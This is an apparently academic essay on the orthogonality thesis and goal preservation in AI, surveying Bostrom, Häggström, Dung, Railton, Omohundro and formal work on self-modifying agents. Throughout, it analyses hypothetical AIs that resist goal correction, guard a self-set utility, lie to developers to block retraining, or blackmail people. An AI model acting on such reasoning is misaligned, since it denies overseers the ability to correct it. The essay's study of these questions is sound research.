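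On the strict Humean view, an AI can be wrong about means but never about a final goal. A slightly more generous version allows that it can also be wrong about consistency. On either version, it can still rationalise a final goal. When the approval-seeking assistant argues that approval matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, it gives a false account of why it seeks approval. Hume observed that if he wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and someone convinces him that it isn't, he stops wanting it. But if the assistant loses its argument and still wants approval just as much, its desire never depended on the argument. Correcting its mistake about why it had the goal would leave the goal unchanged.

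## Would greater intelligence lead an AI to better goals?

Neither Hume's view of reason nor Parfit's guarantees that a more intelligent AI would have better goals, but many people expect intelligence to help. Humans sometimes give up cruel or pointless aims after thinking about them, so an AI that thinks far better than we do might give up such aims more quickly. People have disputed this for years, and most of the argument concerns a single thesis.

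### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human beings in virtually every field, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

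By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. With this definition, he didn't have to decide whether Parfit was right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, because someone with this indifference could still be an excellent planner. He also didn't have to agree with Hume that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Even if beliefs about right and wrong can move an agent by themselves, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or it might plan superbly without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom preferred the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without being reasonable in any broader sense.

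The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open which are likely. A person of any height can own any breed of dog, but we can't infer from this how many tall people own dachshunds. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, presents a stronger version, in which an agent that pursues a strange goal need be no harder to create than the goal is to achieve. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. But this too is a claim about what a designer could build. Training might rarely produce such a mind, and an AI trained on human writing is certainly not a random draw from all possible minds.

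*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that an intelligent AI could be unfriendly, then proceeding as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. The complaint is fair against anyone who uses the modest claim alone to predict that AI will be hostile. But that claim does answer people who think intelligence would guarantee good goals, and they need their own argument for that view.

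### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offered one. They reconstructed the standard case for thinking that AI might wipe out humanity, known as existential risk, roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
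3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's survival.

Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would have general intelligence and outdo them at nearly everything. The kind of intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that someone else has supplied. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

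They think the argument still fails if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, they doubt that it is compatible with every goal, because people reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to question why she did it, and a system better than us at everything should be able to do the same. If it means only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that we would lose control. Go programs already play at a superhuman level and threaten no one, since they process nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, such a program would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off.

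Müller and Cannon compared a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagined a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect such a program to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. A program that considers bribery is already reasoning about more than the game, and Müller and Cannon saw no principled reason why it would not also realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things matter more than Go.

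They identified four ways in which a generally intelligent AI might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They replied that all four conflict with experience, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that an intelligent agent can revise its goals, but not that every intelligent agent would revise a bad one. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some wouldn't.

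### Häggström's four answers

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) considered each possibility. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He rejected the idea that it might revise its goals without acting on the new ones. In AI theory, a system's goal is whatever it acts to bring about, so a system that announced a new goal of preserving ecosystems but kept making paperclips would still have the old goal.

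Häggström was less sure whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect. It would constantly examine its instrumental goals to find good ones, but it might have little occasion to examine its final goals. People seem to question their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a more intelligent being would question its own even more. Häggström admitted that this was a wild extrapolation, and thought the answer might depend on how developers design the system.

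Häggström's main argument was that reflection would rarely lead an AI to change its goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers adopting ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and the standard it has is its present goal, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips. The answer will nearly always be to keep its present goal. He allowed for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the first one and destroy every paperclip it found, but promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise, if the first AI adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

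Häggström gave a similar answer about the Go program. The program could consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but greater intelligence would also make it less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If utility means the number of Go games won, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as that number stays the same. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program can recognise that killing everyone would reduce utility without being motivated to avoid it.

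### Is this an argument or a definition?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip AI couldn't take a broader view, see that ecosystems matter more, and change its goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make as many paperclips as possible until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

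On its own, this is a definition. If the woman who wants to live near her grandchildren for its own sake thought it over for a year and decided to enter a convent instead, we would normally say that her final goal had changed. In Häggström's usage, her final goal had always been to live near her grandchildren until she found something better, so nothing she did could count as dropping it for a worthier one. We can use the words this way, but then the claim that an AI won't revise its final goal doesn't help us predict whether an AI that makes paperclips today will still be making them next year. An AI with a fixed goal and one with the open-ended goal could behave identically until one of them switched.

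An agent that judges everything, including its own goals, by one fixed measure will ordinarily have no reason to give up that measure. Müller and Cannon accept that the usual mathematical models of AI work this way, because the designer supplies the measure and the models leave no room to revise it. Whether the argument applies to real systems depends on whether they work like the models. People don't seem to judge everything by one fixed measure. Häggström attributed their flexibility to confusion about what they want, and thought the closest human equivalent of the AI's single-mindedness was an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But training on human text and human ratings doesn't write one explicit measure into an AI system either. If it produces many loosely connected dispositions, as upbringing does in people, the system could use some of them to criticise others.

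Häggström acknowledged that his reply to Lindenfors "has a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggested two other explanations for why people revise their goals when an AI might not. One is that the true human counterpart of an AI's final goal is a basic drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse food for causes they have thought about and adopted. Dung's other suggestion is that AI training may fix a system's goals by a process that doesn't involve its reasoning. This claim needs evidence from training.

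### If there are moral truths

Häggström thought that most of his argument would fail if there were a standard for goals that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. The case for such a standard has three premises:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has a motive to do it.

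It follows that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have a motive to do what is right. Häggström called the combination of claims behind this conclusion the Moral Realism Tall Order. He was sceptical of it, and added that it might not save us even if it were true. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral superintelligence might rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

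According to Müller and Cannon, who cite the philosopher David Chalmers, Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. If Kant was right, an AI that became vastly more intelligent might also become vastly more moral. Its developers would then have less to fear from it, but also less control over it, since it could reject the goals they had given it as irrational. If Hume was right, greater intelligence would leave the AI's basic values as training had set them. The Kantian argument also requires that intelligence bring rationality in Kant's demanding sense, and not just cleverness. Even if rational agents do converge on morality, this may apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, according to an article on the Oxford University Press blog (2015), and a machine could be extremely good at changing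 the world without having any.

Realism and internalism both have substantial support among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On the second question, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motive to do it. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would be both realists and internalists (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the share who accept both premises is probably lower.

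Dung grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence moral. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but have no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely judging acts to be right, and perhaps uses the word "right" only for what other people call right. Similarly, an AI could explain why killing is wrong better than any philosopher and still kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalism implies only that its explanation wasn't a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting". Weaker forms of internalism leave even more room for such an AI, because they hold that moral judgements motivate people only under some further condition, such as being psychologically normal.

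Dung's reply seems right, though the original argument is still logically valid. If sincere moral judgement requires a motive, then the murderous AI doesn't fully know the moral truths it recites. The premise to reject is that enough intelligence guarantees moral knowledge. Bostrom had already allowed that an agent might plan impeccably while lacking some faculty needed to grasp moral facts. A moral realist can object that such an AI would be inferior to us in at least one field, and so not a superintelligence. But that inferiority would protect us only if lacking the faculty also made the AI worse at science, planning or persuasion.

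### Are moral and general ability connected?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) argued that greater intelligence might lead an AI to better goals. He proposed a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations. If both abilities share a root, nobody could remove an AI's ethics without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

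Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. Infants rely on their senses and on the people around them before they have proof that either is reliable, and an infant who waited for proof would never learn anything. To predict what adults will do, infants have to work out what others want and believe, even when it differs from what they want and believe themselves. This understanding also shows in how they treat people. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without being encouraged or promised a reward. By three or four, they resist rules from adults that they see as harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but children can take on roles in a shared task and then divide the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees can't do. Railton thinks this willingness to cooperate explains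 much of the later difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, because it makes language and shared knowledge possible.

Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, a trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man beside the track, who will step in front of it and die. Between 60% and 70% of the students said that you shouldn't beckon. In another case, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die. Here 70% to 90% said that you should wave, although the number of deaths is the same. Most students said they would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, using the same mental models they use to predict behaviour. He acknowledges that the polls were not controlled experiments.

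Psychopaths seem to be further evidence of the connection, since they tend to have problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others. Railton concedes that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time, but they do so by exploiting communities of more trusting people. He doubts that they could build such a community themselves.

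Dung replies that this evidence concerns moral ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. An agent can use its understanding of other people to help or deceive them, and a con artist may understand his victim's hopes as well as a close friend does. The evidence about psychopaths is also hard to extend to AI, since a disorder of the human brain can damage two abilities without either depending on the other. Railton's concession about manipulative people is also significant. Human beings had to cooperate for thousands of years to build up their knowledge, but developers can give it to an AI as text, so the AI could benefit from that cooperation without becoming cooperative itself.

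Railton ends by hoping that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". That would give the machines an instrumental reason to treat us well, but the reason would disappear once they could manage without us. We would have more lasting protection if, as he suggests, trust and cooperation are part of how a general intelligence learns. But he offers this as a possible way to develop AI and doesn't claim that every superintelligence would have to develop this way.

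Dung's positive evidence for the orthogonality thesis comes from reinforcement learning. Developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and they can train a system to score very highly under nearly any rule, however pointless. Systems trained on video games have found loopholes that let them collect points by moving in circles forever. A system's skill at a task seems not to depend on whether the task is worth doing.

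This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Dung himself leaves open whether every reward function could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If only certain rewards can, they would also limit the goals of the resulting system. Second, a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. For example, humans evolved under selection for reproduction, yet they invented birth control.

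### Would competition eliminate pointless goals?

In April 2026, a writer using the name lumpenspace posted *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post uses the comparison with evolution to argue against expecting powerful AIs to have simple, arbitrary goals. Lumpenspace concedes that a brilliant paperclip-maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but disputes that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would remain devoted to some trivial goal that emerged during training.

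Lumpenspace argues that such a goal is hard to keep. An AI that wants paperclips has to hold on to the concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes radically. It has to keep wanting them after discovering that the desire is only an accident of training, and it has to refuse any change to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, it competes with systems that want intelligence and power for their own sake and don't have these constraints. Lumpenspace, drawing on the writer Nick Land, expects these systems to win, and offers human history as weak evidence. Our ancestors wanted to gain status and explore the next valley, and these urges, combined with general intelligence, led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

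The usual reply is that an AI can value intelligence as a means, doing science and accumulating computers for as long as that is useful and making its paperclips later. Lumpenspace answers that such an AI could behave like its rivals for a while, but that this doesn't show its motives would survive prolonged competition as well as theirs. That depends on how much keeping its original goal would handicap the AI, which the post doesn't estimate. The handicap seems small for a mind capable of running a solar system.

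A reader objected that natural selection often favours simple creatures, such as ants, and that huge numbers of small agents that need few resources, copy themselves and mutate quickly might beat a few very intelligent ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

An AI with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might gain a decisive lead, disable all its rivals and then face no competition. Lumpenspace accepts that this is a strong objection and calls it the real crux, but replies that the AI would still have to watch for new threats, maintain itself and control its descendants, all of which take a great deal of intelligence. That is probably true, but needing to stay intelligent gives the AI no obvious reason to stop wanting paperclips.

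Even if the argument succeeds, competition favours goals that help agents survive and expand, and lumpenspace says the winners may not care whether we live. Cushman made a similar concession about the benefits of rationalising. The argument also doesn't require any AI to discover that its goal is mistaken, because AIs whose goals put them at a disadvantage could lose without changing their minds.

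Häggström reports a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to picture an AI's final goal as moving through the space of all possible goals as the AI revises it. These positions then differ on where the goal could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could rest almost anywhere, whereas if the argument from moral realism is right, it could rest only at the true morality. There might also be a limited number of resting places, some good and some terrible. Developers would then have to make sure that an AI started near a good one, because its own reflection could just as easily take it to a bad one.

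### Do language models get human values along with their intelligence?

The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work without values. In living things, the two evolved together. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both an evaluation and a prediction. Values also direct an animal's attention to what matters. Without them, any reasoner would face the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant from endless possibilities. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns gives 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. Heylighen concludes that an AI that had to judge every step by its contribution to one fixed goal could never work out what to do.

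Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they continue a text in a plausible way, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the texts they learned from. He argues that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible won't suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing it has learned makes this a likely continuation.

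This is a good reason to expect a language model to start with many human values, and the paperclip story seems remote from how such models work. But the frame problem supports only the conclusion that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most possibilities, and Heylighen doesn't show that this way has to be humane. Chess programs, for example, play far better than people without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they can estimate which positions are promising, and the only value those estimates involve is winning.

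Plausible continuations can also be immoral, since people write about fraud and revenge as well as kindness. Heylighen warns that a model trying to help a user who is about to be fired might find incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He relies on further training to prevent this. But Dung includes language models in his argument because developers do much of that training by reinforcement learning.

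A more modest version of the argument may still hold. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, accepts that facts alone can't justify a final goal, but argues that this tells us little about how an AI would pursue one. A model with the goal of raising a company's profits might have learned, as part of learning about business, that poisoning competitors is unacceptable. Its methods could then be fairly decent even if its final goal took no account of people. But they might not stay decent for long if training rewarded profits and nobody checked how the model made them.

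Heylighen makes one exception to his generally reassuring view. If AI agents could copy themselves with small variations, and those best at copying spread rather than those most useful to people, they could evolve values that conflict with ours. They might compete with us for electricity, for example, and their intelligence would make them more dangerous. So even on his account, present models get their decent values from the people whose writing they learned from and from what their users wanted, and a more intelligent system with a different history could have much worse values.

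## Would an AI able to change its goals choose to keep them?

Häggström's argument that reflection would rarely change a paperclip AI's goal belongs to an older line of thought about goal preservation, meaning an agent's efforts to stop anything from changing its present final goals. Developers already let some language models edit their own written instructions, and a more capable system might find ways to rewrite its goals. Many writers on AI risk expect it would choose not to. If they are right, an AI would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, and greater intelligence would mostly make it better at doing so.

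### The standard argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the numbers by which they rank outcomes, from modification. The argument goes like this:

1. Changing a goal is an act, and its main effect is on what the agent does afterwards.
2. An agent chooses between acts by asking which will best serve the goals it has when it chooses.
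3. An agent with different goals will usually do less for the present ones.
4. So the agent will usually choose to keep its present goals.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would go on to destroy what it now cares about, so it has good reason not to listen.

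Omohundro also expected such an agent to study itself, because its designers may have buried its goals in a complicated algorithm. If it rewrote its code without knowing exactly what those goals were, it might change them by accident and then work against the original ones. This kind of reflection requires the agent to find out what its goals are, but not to ask whether they are worth having.

Bostrom made the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity" but restricted it to final goals, since any intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal once it finds a better means. He thought keeping its final goals could matter more to a software agent than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy ends, as long as the others keep pursuing the same goals.

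People seem much less concerned about keeping their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or want to experience being a parent. Either way, a goal she already has explains the change. But Bostrom also allows that people often don't know what their final goals are, and that their goals can conflict. The standard argument fits an agent with one clear goal much better than it fits her.

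### Paperclips or cakes

The second step does most of the work. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips makes 10 a day and has two days to run. Overnight it can switch to wanting cakes, and it would then make no more paperclips but bake 30 cakes on the second day. Whether it should switch depends on how it scores the future:

| Scoring rule | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to cakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
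| By its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | It keeps its goal |
| By the goal it will hold each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 | It switches |

An AI that follows the second rule chooses cakes over paperclips because cakes are easier to produce in quantity, not because it has discovered that they are better. If it could come to want grains of sand, and could collect a million in a day, it would prefer that goal to either of the others.

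Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned these rules into formal definitions and proved how agents that follow them behave. At each step of their model, an agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have next. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If h₁, h₂ and so on stand for everything that has happened up to each step, then an agent of the first type, which they call realistic, starts out by maximising the expected value of

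u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

Its original function u₁ scores every step. The agent also predicts its later actions correctly, from whatever goals it will have by then. An agent of the second type, which they call hedonistic, maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

so the function it has just adopted scores each step. (On this stricter version, an AI that chose cakes during the first day would give that day's paperclips no credit. Switching would then score 30 instead of 40, which still beats 20.)

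Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives everything the maximum utility of 1. Its total score is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, compared with 5 for an agent that keeps its original goal and averages 0.5 per step. They imagine a generally intelligent chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1. It then no longer needs to win at chess, only to prevent anyone from changing the setting back. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving.

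Everitt and colleagues also considered an ignorant agent, which uses its present goal to score the future but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does. In the paperclip example, it would expect 20 paperclips whether or not it switched to cakes, so it might switch by accident and end up with 10. They proved that all self-modifications look equally good to such an agent.

For the realistic agent, they proved that every later version of itself will act as well, judged by the original goal, as the original would have. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy, its rule for choosing actions, and πₜ the policy it has given itself by step t. If Q₁(h, a) is the score that the original goal gives to action a after history h, then

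Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history that the agent's own choices can lead to. The proof is the standard argument made exact. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise, that choice would score lower than leaving its policy alone, and an agent that chooses optimally would not make it.

This doesn't strictly show that the agent keeps its goal, because it may change itself in any way that leaves its behaviour equally good by the old standard, such as by adopting faster code. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), concluded that the agent would never modify itself, but Hibbard assumed that it would do so only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and got the weaker but more secure result that even an agent that breaks ties at random will make only harmless changes.

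### How much the proof establishes

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent serves its original goal well, because they define a realistic agent as one that pursues that goal with full knowledge of what its choices will lead to. Their theorem is mainly useful for showing what an AI would have to be like for the standard argument to apply.

A later survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), lists three requirements for an agent to keep its goals. The agent must evaluate future scenarios using a model of the world and its current utility function, be able to predict how changing itself would affect its later behaviour, and have a reward function that does not itself favour such changes. Several common kinds of reinforcement learning fail at least one requirement. Model-free methods, which learn what to do from past scores without building a model of the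 world, fail the first. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, fails the second. A system that learns its reward function, as when a second model imitates human raters, may fail the third.

A language model trained by model-free methods could still care about keeping its goals, because the training method doesn't by itself determine how the finished system plans. A system that has learned to plan from human writing might well consider how a change in its goals would affect what it cares about. The theorem can't settle whether it would, so one would have to study the system to find out. Koen Holtman, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), adds that even for agents of the realistic type, the incentive to preserve their goals doesn't guarantee that they will, and reports simulations in which such an agent fails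 to preserve its reward function.

Developers might not want the realistic agent anyway. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist if developers tried to correct a badly specified first goal. It would also resist learning that works by replacing its goal. Suppose developers give an assistant a rough guess at what users want and plan to replace that guess as evidence comes in. A realistic assistant would judge each planned replacement by the rough guess, so it would prefer to turn itself into an assistant that never learned.

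This problem arises only if learning replaces the goal. If the assistant's goal from the start is to give users what would help them, evidence changes its beliefs about how to achieve that goal, but not the goal itself. Bostrom drew the same distinction for people, who want their beliefs about their final goals to improve with self-knowledge. So an AI that firmly preserved its goal of helping people could still correct many of its beliefs about how to help them. For instance, it could learn that a food parcel had made someone ill. But it could not use this method to replace its goal with a better one, nor could an AI with a cruel goal use it to adopt a kind one.

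Designers might also build goals that give an agent no incentive to keep or change them, which is the aim of *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). The paper includes a test for whether a goal encourages an agent to tamper with it. The test caps the score for ending up with a different goal at the score for keeping the present one. If the agent's best actions change as a result, it had an incentive to tamper. The AI that scored each day by that day's goal had this incentive, because the cap cuts its score for switching from 40 to 20 and removes its reason to switch. The cap makes no difference to the AI that scored everything by paperclips, because switching scored only 10.

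### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They reject the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that it does require this of an agent that scores the future by its present goal. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which they call means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who expect AIs to preserve their goals rely on means-rationality because they want a prediction that holds for any capable agent, whatever it thinks about reasons for ends.

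In the example, the AI wants paperclips on the first day and makes 10 of them. On the second day it wants cakes and bakes 30. Each day it takes the means to the goal it has that day. It makes fewer paperclips than it could have, but the shortfall occurs after paperclips have stopped being its goal. Southan and colleagues claim that an AI that dropped its goal would not break any rule of instrumental rationality. They don't predict that AIs will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

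The obvious reply is that the AI's mistake comes earlier, when it decides to switch while it still has the goal. Late on the first day, it still wants paperclips and knows that if it switches, it won't make any tomorrow. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to making the second ten, and the AI fails to take it. A student who wants to pass tomorrow's exam acts irrationally in the same way if she throws away her only alarm clock tonight.

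Southan and colleagues agree that throwing away the alarm clock is irrational, because it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack the means to one's goal. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. The student who throws away her clock will still want to pass when she oversleeps, whereas an AI that gives up its goal will no longer have that goal by the time this makes it fail.

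This answer is wrong about why the student's choice is irrational, which is that she wants to pass and throws away her clock knowing that this will probably make her fail. Her choice of means would still be irrational if a neighbour's dog happened to wake her in time, and she could fail without being irrational if she kept the clock and it broke. The AI's choice on the first night is irrational for the same reason, if it wants there to be 20 paperclips at the end.

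An AI that changed its goals might later want something else, and whether it would object to that beforehand may depend on the kind of goals it has. Someone who plans to have curry on Friday probably won't mind if she would rather have pizza by then, because she wanted the curry on the assumption that she would still fancy it. But if a father who wants his daughter to be safe were offered a pill that would make him stop caring about her, he wouldn't be reassured that he would no longer mind what happened to her after taking it. He wants her to be safe in the future whether or not he still cares about her then.

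Southan and colleagues are right about goals like the first. An AI whose only aim each day was to make that day's paperclips would have no instrumental reason to make sure it wanted paperclips tomorrow. Whether it kept its goal overnight or switched to cakes, it would still have today's 10 paperclips, so both options would score the same by today's goal. Goals like the father's don't have this timing problem. The formal results about realistic agents concern such goals, because the original utility function scores every future step. An assistant would have the first kind of goal if it wanted only to answer the present question well, and the second kind if it wanted people to get good answers for years to come.

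Goals can also concern the future without being quantities to maximise. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that predictions like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Promoting a goal of making paperclips naturally means making more paperclips likely, but it is less clear what promoting honesty means. Suppose an AI's goal is never to lie, and it learns that its developers plan to make it less honest. By lying to them once, it could prevent the change and thousands of later lies. It should tell this lie if its goal is that there be as few lies as possible, but if its goal is not to lie now, whatever happens later, it should tell the truth and accept the change.

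The timing problem gains some support from the reading of instrumental rationality that Humeans used against Korsgaard. On that reading, an agent must either take the means to its end or give up the end, so it can satisfy the rule by giving up the end. An AI that stopped caring about paperclips, including the second day's output, at the very moment it decided to switch would be consistent throughout. It couldn't consistently go on wanting 20 paperclips while choosing to make 10. Instrumental rationality therefore doesn't require any agent to keep its goals. But something has to cause the AI to give up its goal, and the desire for paperclips ordinarily can't. Another desire could, as could a judgement that paperclips don't matter, further training, or a fault in the code. The standard prediction that an AI will keep its goals still holds for one that judges everything by the number of paperclips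 there will ever be. It is much less informative about an AI with short-term, conditional or conflicting goals.

Training may well give an AI conflicting goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its final goals without helping it achieve all of them taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. An assistant might want both approval and prosperous users, and find that its desire for approval kept leading it to flatter them. If it were a perfect maximiser, it would already strike the best balance between the two by its own standards, and deleting either desire could only make things worse. But if its desire for approval tended to override its concern for users when it shouldn't, the assistant could have a good instrumental reason to remove that final goal, much as a smoker might gladly take a pill to get rid of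 the craving.

### When it pays to change

An agent with a stable goal can sometimes serve that goal best by changing it. Omohundro described three such cases in 2008. In the first, the agent has a goal that refers to its own goals. In the second, it deletes part of a utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. In the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might adopt the goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, even at great cost to itself, and show this goal to its enemies to deter attacks. Bostrom's similar list includes agents that adopt the goal of keeping their word so that others will trade with them.

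*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) analyses cases like these. In one, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Suppose her help would let it make 100 extra paperclips, and rewarding her would mean making 10 fewer. Once she has helped, a pure paperclip maximiser gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the AI gets no extra paperclips. If it first changes itself to strongly dislike breaking promises, and she can see the change, she helps and it ends up with 90 extra paperclips, which is better even by its old goal. The change has to be real, because an AI that still wanted only paperclips would break its promise to get the other 10.

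A reputation for honesty might ordinarily serve the same purpose. Miller and colleagues think it would work less well for AIs that can modify themselves, because an AI that had cheated could later regain trust by visibly changing its goals, and so would have less to lose by cheating. In most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function, they say, it expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can observe at least part of its function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would keep its goal. Many evenly matched AIs might each give up a little of their original goals at a time for small advantages, until they all had nearly the same goal, one suited to survival.

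In Häggström's ultimatum, a stronger AI uses a threat and a promise to make the paperclip AI adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. This case meets all three conditions. The stronger AI can read the paperclip AI's source code, so pretending to adopt the goal won't help.

Häggström noted that whether the paperclip AI gives in depends on how it makes decisions. It gives in if it chooses acts for what they will cause or for what they are evidence of. It might not if it follows functional decision theory, a newer proposal in which an agent asks what would follow if its whole way of deciding produced a given answer. An AI known to refuse all threats may receive fewer of them, and Häggström says this protection against blackmail was part of the motivation for the theory. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story in which an AI gets similar protection by changing its goals, giving itself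 an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail.

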